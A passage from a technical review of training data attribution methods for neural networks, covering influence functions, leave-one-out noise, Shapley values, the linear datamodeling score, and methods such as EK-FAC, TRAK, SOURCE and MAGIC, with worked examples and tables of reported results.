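| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only twenty removals, the individual figures are rough. The PBRF column is higher in every row, though only modestly for LeNet. Pearson correlations with the PBRF ranged from 0.81 to 0.99.

Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples, and that leaving out the effect of extra training is an advantage. This is convincing for finding examples the trained model is still sensitive to, but less convincing for finding out whether the model would have learned a fact without a certain text, because the PBRF describes a small adjustment to a model that has already learned from that text. In the two-parameter model above, the PBRF for the second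 example is 0, yet models trained without that example get the query wrong by 1 on average.

### Noise from random starts and data order

The effect of removing one text and retraining from scratch is hard to measure. Suppose that the logit difference on a prompt has a standard deviation of 0.1 across random runs, and that removing the text lowers its average by 0.001. A researcher would have to train about 80,000 models with the text and 80,000 without it for that shift to be twice its standard error. If removing a whole group of texts shifts the average by 0.1, eight models of each kind are enough.

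This also limits what a test of influence functions can show. If the effects of different texts vary by about 0.001, even perfect predictions of the average effects would correlate at only about 0.01 with the results of one random retraining per text. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore describe leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy" in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*.

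There are two ways to deal with the noise. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models and ask how removing an example changes the distribution of the query. The mean influence is the change in the query's average, but removing an example can also change the variance or the whole shape of the distribution. In the two-parameter model, removing the second example lowers the query's average from 2 to 1. If the starting values of a and b are independent and each has a variance of 1, the removal also raises the query's variance from 0 to 0.5.

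In a small regression task, removing the example that most changed the distribution of results shifted the average only modestly but made the results vary much more between runs. A different example had the largest mean influence. On MNIST, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to find images whose removal would reduce the variance between runs, and retraining confirmed the prediction. This method could help make training results more repeatable.

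There is also a proof that influence functions don't need a loss with a single minimum. If a run settles into a local minimum, the derivative of its final parameters with respect to an example's weight approaches the influence formula at that minimum, apart from a component along flat directions. The proof assumes, among other things, that training steps shrink gradually and that the example doesn't push along those flat directions. To estimate how query results would be distributed after removing an example, researchers can train several models and shift each model's result by its own influence estimate.

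A derivative describes only the effect of small changes in weight. In the two-parameter model, even a tiny weight on the second example would eventually bring every run to a = 2, so the influence estimate is 0 in all of them. The starting values matter only if the example is removed completely, and averaging influence estimates over more runs would not reveal their effect.

Ilyas and Engstrom remove the noise from the question instead. In single-model attribution, the researcher keeps the starting values, the data order and every other random choice fixed, and asks how this particular run would have ended without the example. Their argument begins with the error of predictions about new runs:

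expected squared error = (prediction − average query)² + variance of the query across runs

The second term comes from the random choices in training, not from the data, so no method can reduce it while those choices vary. With a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs, even a perfect prediction of the average has a typical error of 0.1 on any one run. Fixing the random choices makes this term zero.

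Single-model attribution is suited to investigating one existing model, such as finding out why a deployed system gave a certain answer. Distributional attribution suits decisions about future training, such as which texts to leave out, because the next run will have different random choices. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging perfect single-model predictions over many runs would also give the average effect, but we can't work out the effect in one run from the average. Still, a precise answer about one run may depend heavily on that run's arbitrary data order.

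### Duplicates, groups and Shapley values

Leaving out one example at a time also misses effects that only a group has. Suppose that a query is 1 if the model has learned a fact and 0 if it hasn't, and that texts A and B are the only ones that bear on it:

| What the model needs | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Shapley value of each text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either text | −1 × 0 = 0 | 0 | −1 | ½ |
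| Both texts | −1 | −1 | −1 | ½ |

If two training texts are duplicates and either one is enough, removing only one changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 0. If the model needs both texts, removing either one has the same effect as removing the pair, −1, so the individual effects add up to −2.

Influence functions estimate a group's effect by adding the estimates for its members, because a first-order approximation has no terms for combinations of examples. This additivity assumption can fail even in a simple model. Fitting a single number to 1, 2, 3, 10 and 10 gives the mean, 5.2. Removing one 10 lowers it by 1.2, and removing both lowers it by 3.2, more than twice as much. Influence functions estimate drops of 0.96 and 1.92, which are off by 0.24 for one 10 and 1.28 for both.

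The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, takes combinations into account. For an example z, it is the average change in the query when z is added, taken over every order in which the training examples could be added one at a time. If either text is enough, whichever comes first contributes 1 and the other 0, so each gets ½. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) describes this family of methods as treating training like a cooperative game. The family also includes the Banzhaf value, which in its standard form gives every subset of the other examples equal weight.

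Shapley values add up to the total difference in the query between training on all the data and training on none. This makes them useful for dividing credit or payment, but they don't predict the effect of removing a text. Each text gets ½ in both rows of the table, yet removing A has no effect in one row and destroys the behaviour in the other. Computing exact values also requires training a model on every subset of the data, which means over a million models for 20 examples, so researchers have to estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

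In practice, influence scores can still identify groups of training examples that affect a model's accuracy. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained five language models with about 67 million parameters on Wikipedia text and tested 15 grammatical phenomena. They set aside sentences that directly contained a phenomenon, removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences from the rest (about 2.5% of the data), and retrained with the same starting values and data order. For all 15 phenomena and all five models, accuracy fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

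Removing the sentences chosen for one phenomenon also had a specific effect: it lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on other phenomena by only 0.3. This is strong evidence that the scores can pick out a useful group. It doesn't test additivity, because Dai and colleagues scaled the scores to keep large gradients from dominating and didn't use their sum to predict how far accuracy would fall.

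Predictions of the effect's size get worse as the group of removed examples grows. Bae and colleagues found that the linearisation error rose sharply when they removed more examples, and the warm-start gap grew too. Ilyas and Engstrom's predictions also became less accurate when they removed 20% of the data instead of 1%.

### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers now often judge attribution methods by removing many random groups instead of single examples. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) takes four steps:

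1. Choose random subsets of the training data, each leaving out the same share of examples.
2. Train a model on each subset and record the query.
3. Predict the query for each subset by adding up the estimated effects of the examples left out.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual values. Researchers usually average it over many queries.

Suppose that a model trained on texts A, B, C and D has a logit difference of 3. An attribution method estimates that removing them changes it by −0.4, −0.3, +0.2 and −0.1, in that order. We leave out every possible pair and retrain:

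| Left out | Predicted | Actual | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| A and D | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2 | 3 |
| B and D | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3 | 2 |
| A and C | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4 | 4 |
| B and C | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5 | 5 |
| C and D | 3.1 | 3.1 | 6 | 6 |

Two ranks differ by 1, so the squared differences sum to 2. For m subsets without ties, the score is

LDS = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / [m(m² − 1)] = 1 − 12/210 ≈ 0.94

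A and B look like near-duplicates, since removing both does far more damage than expected from their separate estimates. The prediction for that pair is wrong by 1.8, but the LDS is still 0.94 because the pair ranks lowest in both the predicted and actual results.

A high LDS shows that the method can rank the effects of random removals of the tested size. It doesn't show that the predicted changes have the right magnitude, or that the method would work for a deliberately chosen group. The test can easily miss redundancy. If each subset leaves out a random 1% of the data, about one subset in 10,000 leaves out both members of a given pair of duplicates. At 50%, about a quarter do.

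The LDS also depends on how researchers retrain. Mlodozeniec and colleagues interpret it as a test of mean influence, with the actual values averaged over random runs. Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix the random choices, so their LDS measures predictions about one run. We can't directly compare scores from the two settings. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also suggest computing versions of the LDS for other changes in the distribution, such as a change in its variance.

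### Do rankings carry over to another run?

A method can have a nearly perfect LDS in one training run and still give little information about the next. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained models with 86 and 152 million parameters on a mixture of web text and made-up arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats: worked examples, single facts, verbal procedures and computer code. They trained the models to multiply and then add, and tested them on 200 problems with the opposite order. They used Ilyas and Engstrom's method to score blocks of 512 tokens.

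The calculation failed over a full run of 30,518 steps. The derivative it carries backwards through training grew by about 0.4% to 0.5% per step, and 44.7% of the scores were not finite. Limiting this growth made the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs, neither clearly better than chance.

Lee and colleagues therefore attributed only short stretches of training that began from a saved model. In the larger model, four stretches of 100 steps had a median LDS of 0.86 to 0.99. The lowest came when the model had just begun to solve the test problems. The training recipe made a large difference in the smaller model:

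| Setting | LDS |
|---|---|
| 256 blocks per step, 100 steps | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 256 blocks per step, 200 steps | 0.28 |
| 256 blocks per step, 400 steps | −0.08 |
| 64 blocks per step | 0.08 |
| 512 blocks per step | 0.97 to 0.99 |

The runs with 512 blocks per step lasted only 25 steps, so their results could reflect the larger batches, the shorter runs or both. Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, still gave an LDS of 0.84.

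The rankings of blocks did not carry over from one run to another. When Lee and colleagues scored identical blocks but changed the batch size, the optimiser or one of its settings, the rank correlations between the scores were between −0.01 and 0.09. Different random seeds gave 0.00 to 0.08, and the top 5% of blocks overlapped about as much as they would by chance. Since the scores predicted retraining well within each validated run, a block's effect probably depends on the run. If scores from two runs correlate at 0.05, two averages, each over 20 runs, would correlate at only about 0.5, so a stable ranking of individual blocks could require many training runs.

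Patterns across whole formats were much more stable. When the skill first appeared, worked examples and single facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common in both the most helpful 5% of blocks and the most harmful 5% as in the data overall. Their average scores were close to zero, so the scores alone didn't show whether the model needed either format.

Lee and colleagues removed one format at a time and continued training for eight epochs, using three seeds for each removal. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 after random removal. Without single facts, it solved 126. Removing verbal procedures or code made less difference. The test problems used the same layout as the worked examples, so part of the drop may come from losing the layout rather than the arithmetic. For decisions about future training data, the effect of removing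 a whole format is still far better evidence than one run's ranking of individual blocks.

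## Computing influence in large models, and how accurate it is

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ entries. At two bytes each, they would fill two million terabytes, and inverting the matrix directly would take around 10²⁷ operations. An influence calculation also needs a gradient for every training example, and the gradients of a million examples would fill another 2,000 terabytes.

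Researchers can avoid writing out the Hessian by using an iterative solver, which needs only the product of the Hessian with a vector at each step. But Hong and colleagues note that these solvers often need thousands of steps, and the work starts again for every new query. Methods for large models therefore approximate the curvature, compress the gradients or do without the inverse Hessian.

### Gradient similarity

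The simplest method leaves out the Hessian and takes the dot product of the query's gradient and the training example's gradient. A training step on example z with learning rate η moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), so it changes the query by about −η ∇f · ∇L(z). TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020, adds up these effects over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

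TracIn score = Σₜ ηₜ ∇f(θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ)

Suppose η is 0.1 and the two gradients are (1, 2) and (3, −1) at the first checkpoint, then (1, 1) and (2, 0) at the second. The score is 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.3, so steps on z at these two points would lower the query by about 0.3. The method stores only the checkpoints and computes one gradient for each example and each query at every checkpoint. It ignores curvature, so it misses how later training can undo the effect of an earlier step.

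### K-FAC and EK-FAC

K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) approximates the Gauss–Newton Hessian one layer at a time and ignores the curvature between layers. Let a be a layer's input, with a constant 1 added for the bias, and let s = Wa be its output before any nonlinear step. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to s, the gradient with respect to the weights W is gaᵀ. The layer's part of the Gauss–Newton Hessian is then

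G_layer = E[(aaᵀ) ⊗ (ggᵀ)]

where E is the average over the data and ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. (For this to equal the Gauss–Newton Hessian, researchers calculate g for outputs drawn from the model's own predictions, not for the true labels.) K-FAC assumes that a and g are independent, so that the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

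G_layer ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ggᵀ] = A ⊗ S

(A ⊗ S)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹

The first weight matrix in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small takes 768 inputs plus a constant and has 3,072 outputs. Its part of the Hessian has about 5.6 trillion entries, but A and S together have only 10 million.

The independence assumption can make K-FAC's curvature estimate too low or too high. If, for a single weight, a and g are both 2 on half the examples and both 0 on the rest, the true curvature is E[a²g²] = 8, but K-FAC gives E[a²] × E[g²] = 2 × 2 = 4. If instead a is 2 on the half where g is 0, and 0 on the half where g is 2, the true curvature is 0 and K-FAC still gives 4. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the average squared gradient along each one, which gives the right answer in both cases. In a real layer, the directions may also be wrong, and EK-FAC doesn't correct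 them.

Fitting EK-FAC requires computing gradients on a sample of the training data and decomposing every A and S. Each decomposition takes time proportional to the cube of the layer's width. Researchers can reuse the result for any number of queries, but they still need a gradient for each training example they score. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) fitted EK-FAC on a million texts for Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The stored result took up 41 GiB, roughly eight times as much as the model's weights at 16 bits each. EK-FAC covers only linear and convolutional layers, so it leaves out other parameters, such as those in normalisation layers.

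### Whether a better Hessian helps

Errors in the curvature matter most in flat directions, where the curvature is small. Zhu and Cangelosi show that, if EK-FAC has the right directions, its error when multiplying a vector by the damped inverse is at most the vector's length times the largest error in 1/(curvature + λ). With λ = 0.01, overestimating the curvature by 0.03 changes 1/(curvature + λ) from 50 to 20 if the true curvature is 0.01, but only from 0.99 to 0.96 if it is 1.

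Hong and colleagues found that, in small networks, attribution generally became less accurate with each further approximation to the Hessian. This wasn't guaranteed, because the influence formula rests on assumptions that networks violate even when the Hessian is exact. The networks classified 8 × 8 images of digits and were small enough to compute the full Hessian. Hong and colleagues removed random halves of the data and averaged the retraining results over 50 seeds, which took about 5,000 retrainings per setting. They measured accuracy with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual results.

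The next table splits the whole decline from the exact Hessian to K-FAC into its steps, for a network with eight layers. Each column adds up to 100%, apart from rounding:

| Approximation added | Share of Hessian error, 10 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 10 epochs | Share of Hessian error, 1,000 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton instead of the exact Hessian | 3.5% | 71.6% | 0.0% | 5.2% |
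| Ignoring curvature between layers | 6.7% | 13.1% | 8.3% | 47.0% |
| EK-FAC within each layer | 29.6% | −2.3% | 50.7% | 8.7% |
| K-FAC instead of EK-FAC | 60.2% | 17.6% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

Hong and colleagues conclude that K-FAC's faulty scaling causes most of the error and most of the loss in attribution quality. The table supports the claim about error for short training, but the claim about attribution quality doesn't follow. After 10 epochs, the Gauss–Newton step added little error but caused most of the LDS loss. After 1,000 epochs, the largest loss came from ignoring the curvature between layers, which both K-FAC and EK-FAC do. The gaps between all the methods also shrank as training converged, so there was less total loss to attribute to each step.

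The experiments included no transformers, and they used a fixed cut-off for flat directions instead of damping. They are good evidence that curvature matters in small networks, but they don't show how much a language model would gain. ASTRA, a 2025 method intended to get this gain at scale, uses EK-FAC as the starting point for an iterative solver. Kreer and colleagues say it needs hundreds of additional steps per query.

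### TRAK and TrackStar: compressing the gradients

TRAK, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the model with a linear approximation around its final parameters. It then multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix, which reduces a billion numbers to, say, 1,024. Dot products between the compressed gradients match those between the original gradients on average. TRAK can still correct for curvature, because a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix is small enough to invert. The full version also averages the scores over several models trained on random subsets of the training data.

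The compression adds noise to the dot products. With 1,024 numbers, the typical error is about 1/√1,024, or 3%, of the product of the two gradients' lengths. This error is small enough to ignore for gradients that point in nearly the same direction, but it can hide a weak relationship, such as a cosine of 0.01.

TrackStar (2024) adds a curvature estimate suited to the task and a correction based on the optimiser's record of past squared gradients. It also usually scales each gradient to the same length. This stops texts with very large gradients from dominating the results, but discards information about the size of each text's effect.

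Both methods store a compressed gradient for every training example in an index. Answering a new query then only requires computing the query's gradient and searching the index for the closest matches. According to Kreer and colleagues, TrackStar has covered 160 billion tokens of training text for a model with 8 billion parameters, and its index can take up 87 terabytes for a dataset such as C4, a large collection of web text.

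### SOURCE: training in segments

The methods so far assume either that every training step leaves a lasting effect or that training has run to a minimum. A calculation for one parameter shows what lies between. Suppose that the loss has a constant curvature h and that removing an example leaves the parameter ηg higher after each step. The rest of the data then multiplies any existing shift by 1 − ηh at every later step. After K steps, the total shift is

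ηg × [1 + (1 − ηh) + … + (1 − ηh)ᴷ⁻¹] = [1 − (1 − ηh)ᴷ] × g/h

With η = 0.1 and K = 100, the three calculations give:

| Curvature h | Adding up the steps | Influence function (g/h) | Actual shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10g | 0.5g | 0.5g |
| 0.001 | 10g | 1,000g | 9.95g |

Gradient similarity is wrong in the steep direction because later steps remove most of the early shift. The undamped influence function is wrong in the flat direction because the parameter would need far more than 100 steps to reach the new minimum.

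SOURCE, which Bae, Grosse and others proposed in 2024, applies this idea to whole networks. It divides training into a few segments and treats the curvature and each example's gradient as constant within a segment. It stores a few checkpoints and fits a separate Hessian approximation for each, so it takes several times as much compute as EK-FAC on the final model. Its estimates don't account for changes within a segment, and they are also affected by errors in the Hessian approximations.

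### MAGIC: differentiating the whole run

MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, drops the assumption of constant segments and calculates the derivative through every training step:

1. Train the model with all random choices fixed, and save some of the intermediate states (the parameters and the optimiser's memory).
2. Calculate the gradient of the query with respect to the final state.
3. Go back one step. Calculate how the weight of each example in that step's batch affected the query, then convert the query's gradient into a gradient with respect to the earlier state.
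4. Repeat until the start of training, and add up each example's contributions.

For example, a parameter θ starts at 0 and is trained with a learning rate of 0.5 on the loss ½(z − θ)². The first step uses z = 1 and the second uses z = 3, so θ moves to 0.5 and then to 1.75. The query is the final θ, and we trace each example's effect on it by working backwards. The 3 moved θ by 0.5 × (3 − 0.5) = 1.25, all of which remained at the end. The 1 moved θ by 0.5, and the second step halved that shift to 0.25.

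Both figures are exactly right. Without the 3, the run ends at 0.5, and without the 1, it ends at 1.5. But removing both lowers the result by 1.75, more than the 1.5 that the separate effects add up to. MAGIC does not account for this kind of interaction because it extrapolates from the derivative at full weight.

Saving every state would take too much space, so for a run of T steps, MAGIC keeps about log T states and recomputes the others when it needs them. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source attribution library, describes an alternative that keeps about √T states and recomputes less. Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. One query on a small image classifier took about 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. However,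 the compute for TRAK and EK-FAC barely rises with more queries, whereas 50 queries with MAGIC take as much compute as 150 to 250 training runs.

### Bayesian influence functions: sampling

Bayesian influence functions replace the inverse Hessian with random movement. If the parameters wander around their trained values but mostly stay where the training loss is low, they move a long way in flat directions and only a little in steep ones. Their spread therefore contains the information that the inverse Hessian would supply. Kreer and colleagues estimate the score in three steps:

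1. Starting from the trained model, take a gradient step on a random batch, with added noise and a pull back towards the trained parameters.
2. Record the loss on every training example and query of interest.
3. Repeat this many times and calculate the covariance between each example's loss and each query.

Under the sign convention above, the influence score is this covariance. If the losses on a text and a query rise and fall together, removing the text should raise the query's loss. For a single parameter, the variance is about 1/(h + γ), where h is the curvature of the total training loss and γ is the strength of the pull. If the loss gradients are g on the text and q on the query, the covariance is about qg/(h + γ), which is the damped influence score.

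The method works for any differentiable network. It needs no gradients for individual examples and stores only the recorded losses, but every draw requires a forward pass on each example and query. Scoring 400 texts against 18 queries with 2,000 draws took 836,000 forward passes. For the largest Pythia models tested, this was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC, mainly because fitting EK-FAC takes so long. That advantage would shrink with many queries, since EK-FAC needs to be fitted only once.

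On an image classifier with 2 million parameters, EK-FAC and the Bayesian method predicted the results of retraining about equally well, and EK-FAC was five times faster. On Pythia-14M, a small language model, the Bayesian method did worse, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling. The amount of noise and the strength of the pull also help define what the score measures, and there is no established way to choose them.

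### Accuracy when the training run is fixed

Quirke and colleagues compared four methods on GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. They calculated scores for 50 test passages and checked them against 400 retrained models:

| Method | LDS | 95% interval | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | ±0.005 | 0.979 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | ±0.039 | 0.431 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | ±0.015 | 0.295 |
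| TrackStar | 0.184 | ±0.015 | 0.206 |

Squaring the Pearson correlations gives a rough idea of the difference. MAGIC's predictions account for about 96% of the variation between retrained models, and EK-FAC's for about 9%. The methods that follow the training run more closely score higher. TrackStar also scores low partly because it compresses gradients, while EK-FAC used full gradients in this test.

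Ilyas and Engstrom's LDS of 0.96 for images came from a ResNet-9 network. MAGIC scored 0.97 on Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on about 300,000 instructions and answers, again with 1% of the data removed. TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance on the same test. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes well, while the other two methods' predictions had the wrong order of magnitude.

Removing more data reduces MAGIC's accuracy more in some settings than in others. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) trained ten ResNet-9 models and found an average LDS of 0.909 with 1% of the images removed and 0.778 with 5%. For a language model fine-tuned on short stories, the LDS was above 0.99 at both percentages. That fine-tuning lasted only 256 steps at a very low learning rate, so the parameters probably moved too little for interactions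 between examples to matter.

The near-perfect scores depend on a fixed run and smooth training, but ordinary training is often not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom had to adjust the optimiser for the language models. They also suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the resulting model as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the influence of any data used in those steps. Even with an adjusted method, Lee and colleagues got poor results over a complete pretraining run.

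The GPT-2 and Gemma figures cover only the fine-tuning data, so they don't show which pretraining texts were responsible for what the model had learned before fine-tuning. MAGIC needs the whole training run, and SOURCE needs intermediate checkpoints. The developers of models such as Llama and Qwen released only the final parameters, so outsiders can use either method on these models only for fine-tuning they have done themselves.

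### Why scores from different tests can't be ranked together

An LDS of 0.5 in one paper may represent a better method than 0.6 in another, because random variation between retrainings limits the score by different amounts. Suppose removing different subsets changes the model's result on a query with a standard deviation of 0.1, and random starting values add independent noise of the same size. Even a perfect prediction of the average effect would then have a correlation of only about 0.71 with the results of single retrainings. Averaging 50 retrainings for each subset, as Hong and colleagues did, would raise this limit to 0.99. Fixing the random choices, as in the GPT-2 comparison, removes it.

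The share of data removed also matters. Hong and colleagues removed half the data, while Ilyas and Engstrom's main results are for removing 1%. Quirke and colleagues don't report the share they removed, so their figures are hard to compare with anyone else's.

Some tests also use the name LDS for a different quantity. The usual LDS ranks the retrained models for each query, whereas the formula in Kreer and colleagues ranks the queries for each retrained model. A method could do well on their formula by recognising which test images are hard for every model, even if it couldn't tell which training images mattered. Kreer and colleagues also trained the scored model for eight epochs and the retrained models for only one, and their results varied substantially between seeds.

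We can therefore compare methods within one test, but the results apply only to what that test measures. In the GPT-2 comparison, MAGIC is by far the best of the four methods at predicting changes to a fixed run. The comparison doesn't show whether MAGIC would have the same lead in predicting the average result of new runs.

### Many queries at once

Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the computation MAGIC needs for hundreds of queries. A single backward pass through training can calculate the influence on any weighted sum of queries, with no more computation than for one query. They run a limited number of these passes on well-chosen sums, then estimate the influence on each query from the results. Each backward pass also requires a forward pass of derivatives through training, which measures how strongly each query's influence scores overlap with those of the measured sum.

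The best choice of sums depends on whether we want a small total error or a good cosine with the true influences for every query. Suppose that two training examples have influences (10, 0) on one query and (0, 1) on another, and that we can run only one pass. If we measure the plain sum, (10, 1), we can estimate the first query's influences as (9.9, 0.99) and the second's as (0.099, 0.0099). The total error is small, but the larger influence in the second estimate belongs to the wrong example, and the estimates' cosines with the true influences are 0.995 and 0.0995. If we first divide the first query by 10, the pass gives (1, 1), and the estimates are (5, 5) and (0.5, 0.5). The total error is much larger, but both cosines are 0.71.

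Chen and colleagues propose one algorithm for each goal. MAGE minimises the total error, while SPELL gives every query similar importance and aims for a high LDS. The distinction matters because influence varies enormously between queries. In their largest set of test images, the top quarter accounted for 99.2% of the total squared influence. These are the LDS results for 500 queries with 1% of the data removed:

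| Method | Images, 50 passes | Images, 100 passes | Stories, 50 passes | Stories, 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One query per pass | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Random sums | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| MAGE | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

SPELL used a fifth of the passes but was much less accurate, reaching about half of MAGIC's score. Chen and colleagues compared SPELL only with other ways of choosing the passes, so we don't yet know whether EK-FAC or SOURCE would do better with the same compute.

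### The largest models and datasets

The size a method can handle depends on whether it has to cover all the training data or only a sample. These are some of the largest reported uses:

| Method | Model size (parameters) | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 72 billion | Not reported |
| EK-FAC | 52 billion | A sample of the pretraining data |
| TRAK | 2 billion | About 300,000 instruction examples |
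| TrackStar | 8 billion | 160 billion tokens |
| SOURCE | 125 million | About 2.4 million tokens |
| MAGIC | 7 billion | 130 million tokens |
| Bayesian influence functions | About 3 billion | 50 million tokens |
| MAGE and SPELL | 92 million | About 1 million tokens |

The figures for TRAK and SOURCE come from comparisons with other methods and are not upper limits. The 72-billion-parameter run tested whether Quirke and colleagues' software could complete the calculation on one machine with eight graphics processors. On the same machine, EK-FAC worked for models with up to 14 billion parameters. The figures for Bayesian influence functions are the limits that Kreer and colleagues give in their 2026 conference slides.

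Quirke and colleagues scaled MAGIC to a model with 7 billion parameters by using LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices instead. They fine-tuned a model whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its training data, then scored each fine-tuning token by its effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the 10% most influential tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed random tokens. This is good evidence that the scores identified useful tokens in a model of that size, but the experiment didn't test whether MAGIC could still predict how large the effects would be.

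## Do influential examples explain the behaviour?

Researchers often read the most influential training examples as an explanation of what a model does. If a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", we might expect the top of the list to contain texts that say so. But a text can state the answer, resemble the query or have changed the model's answer, and none of these guarantees the others. Three invented texts show how they come apart:

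| Training text | States the answer | Shares the query's wording | Probable effect on "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris, the French capital, hosted the talks" | Yes | Partly | Very small if thousands of other texts say the same |
| "The capital of France is a popular destination" | No | Yes | Lowers its probability |
| "Paris, 14 July" | No | No | May raise its probability slightly |

The text about a popular destination trains the model to continue the exact words of the query with "a". If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 60% and "a" 10%, a training step on this text that changes the logits directly, with learning rate η, raises the logit of "a" by 0.9η and lowers that of "Paris" by 0.6η. A search for similar texts would rank this one highly, even though training on it makes "Paris" less likely.

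A training example is relevant to a query if it states the answer or resembles the query, and we can judge this by reading the example. We can't establish its influence this way, because influence depends on the model and on the rest of its training data.

### Early results from large models

Later papers differ in how they describe the findings of Grosse and colleagues, whose largest model had 52 billion parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues cite the study as evidence that surface features affect the scores more than meaning does. Dai and colleagues stress that the influential texts for larger models shared less vocabulary with the query. Both descriptions can be right if surface features matter at every model size but matter less in larger models. Grosse and colleagues also compared their scores with those of slower iterative methods. This comparison tests the calculation of the scores,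 but not whether the model learned from the highest-scoring texts what they appear to teach.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2025) studied models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. As Sindlinger and colleagues report, documents that supported a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. For reasoning, the paper's title states its thesis that models draw on texts that show how to solve a kind of problem. Such a text needn't contain the answer to the query. A worked example that finds the slope between (1, 2) and (3, 8) could help a model find a different slope between two other points, but a search for texts that contain the second answer would miss it.

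Both studies scored only a sample of the pretraining data, so even a perfect ranking could have left out the most influential text.

### When keyword search does better

BM25, a standard keyword search method, ranks texts by how many of the query's words they contain and gives rare words more weight. It uses no information from the model. Yet in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the influence method TrackStar, BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding texts that state the fact in the query.

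Influence functions can miss texts that state a fact without failing, because finding those texts is not their purpose. A text that states a well-known fact may have had little effect, because many others state it too. It also has little effect once the model knows the fact, because its gradient is then small. (TrackStar usually scales all gradients to the same length, so small gradients can't explain its result.) Texts that never state the fact may have made "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about France.

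However, a method that ranks texts badly would also do worse than BM25. Dai and colleagues point out that if a highly ranked text doesn't state the fact, it's unclear whether the text matters in some unexpected way or is just noise.

TracIn's result in an earlier experiment is harder to excuse. In *Towards Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a model on facts it didn't know, so the fine-tuning texts must have supplied most of what it learned about them. BM25 still found the right texts more reliably than TracIn did.

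### Removing a property and searching for it

To learn whether influence finds the right texts, we first need to know which texts were responsible. Sindlinger and colleagues established this by retraining:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and separate the training sentences that contain it from the rest.
2. Train one model on everything and another without those sentences.
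3. Keep the queries that only the full model gets right, since the removed sentences presumably taught it the answer.
4. Rank the training sentences by influence on each of these queries and count how many of the top ten have the property.

They used the GPT-2 small and medium architectures and trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Each query was a minimal pair, such as "The boy hurt himself" and the ungrammatical "The boy hurt herself". They ranked sentences by the difference between two scores:

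contrast = influence on the correct sentence − influence on the incorrect sentence

A training sentence about boys or injuries should affect both members of the pair about equally, so most of its effect cancels. These are the shares of the top ten that had the property, for the best influence method in each case and the models trained on the most data:

| Property | Correct and incorrect example | Influence | BM25 |
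|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | up to 86% | lower |
| Wh-islands | "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | up to 51% | about the same |
| Negative polarity | "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | up to 51% | lower |
| Reflexives | "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general corpus | "Paris is in France" / "Paris is in Germany" | up to 35% | lower |
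| Facts, Wikipedia | as above | up to 26% | lower |

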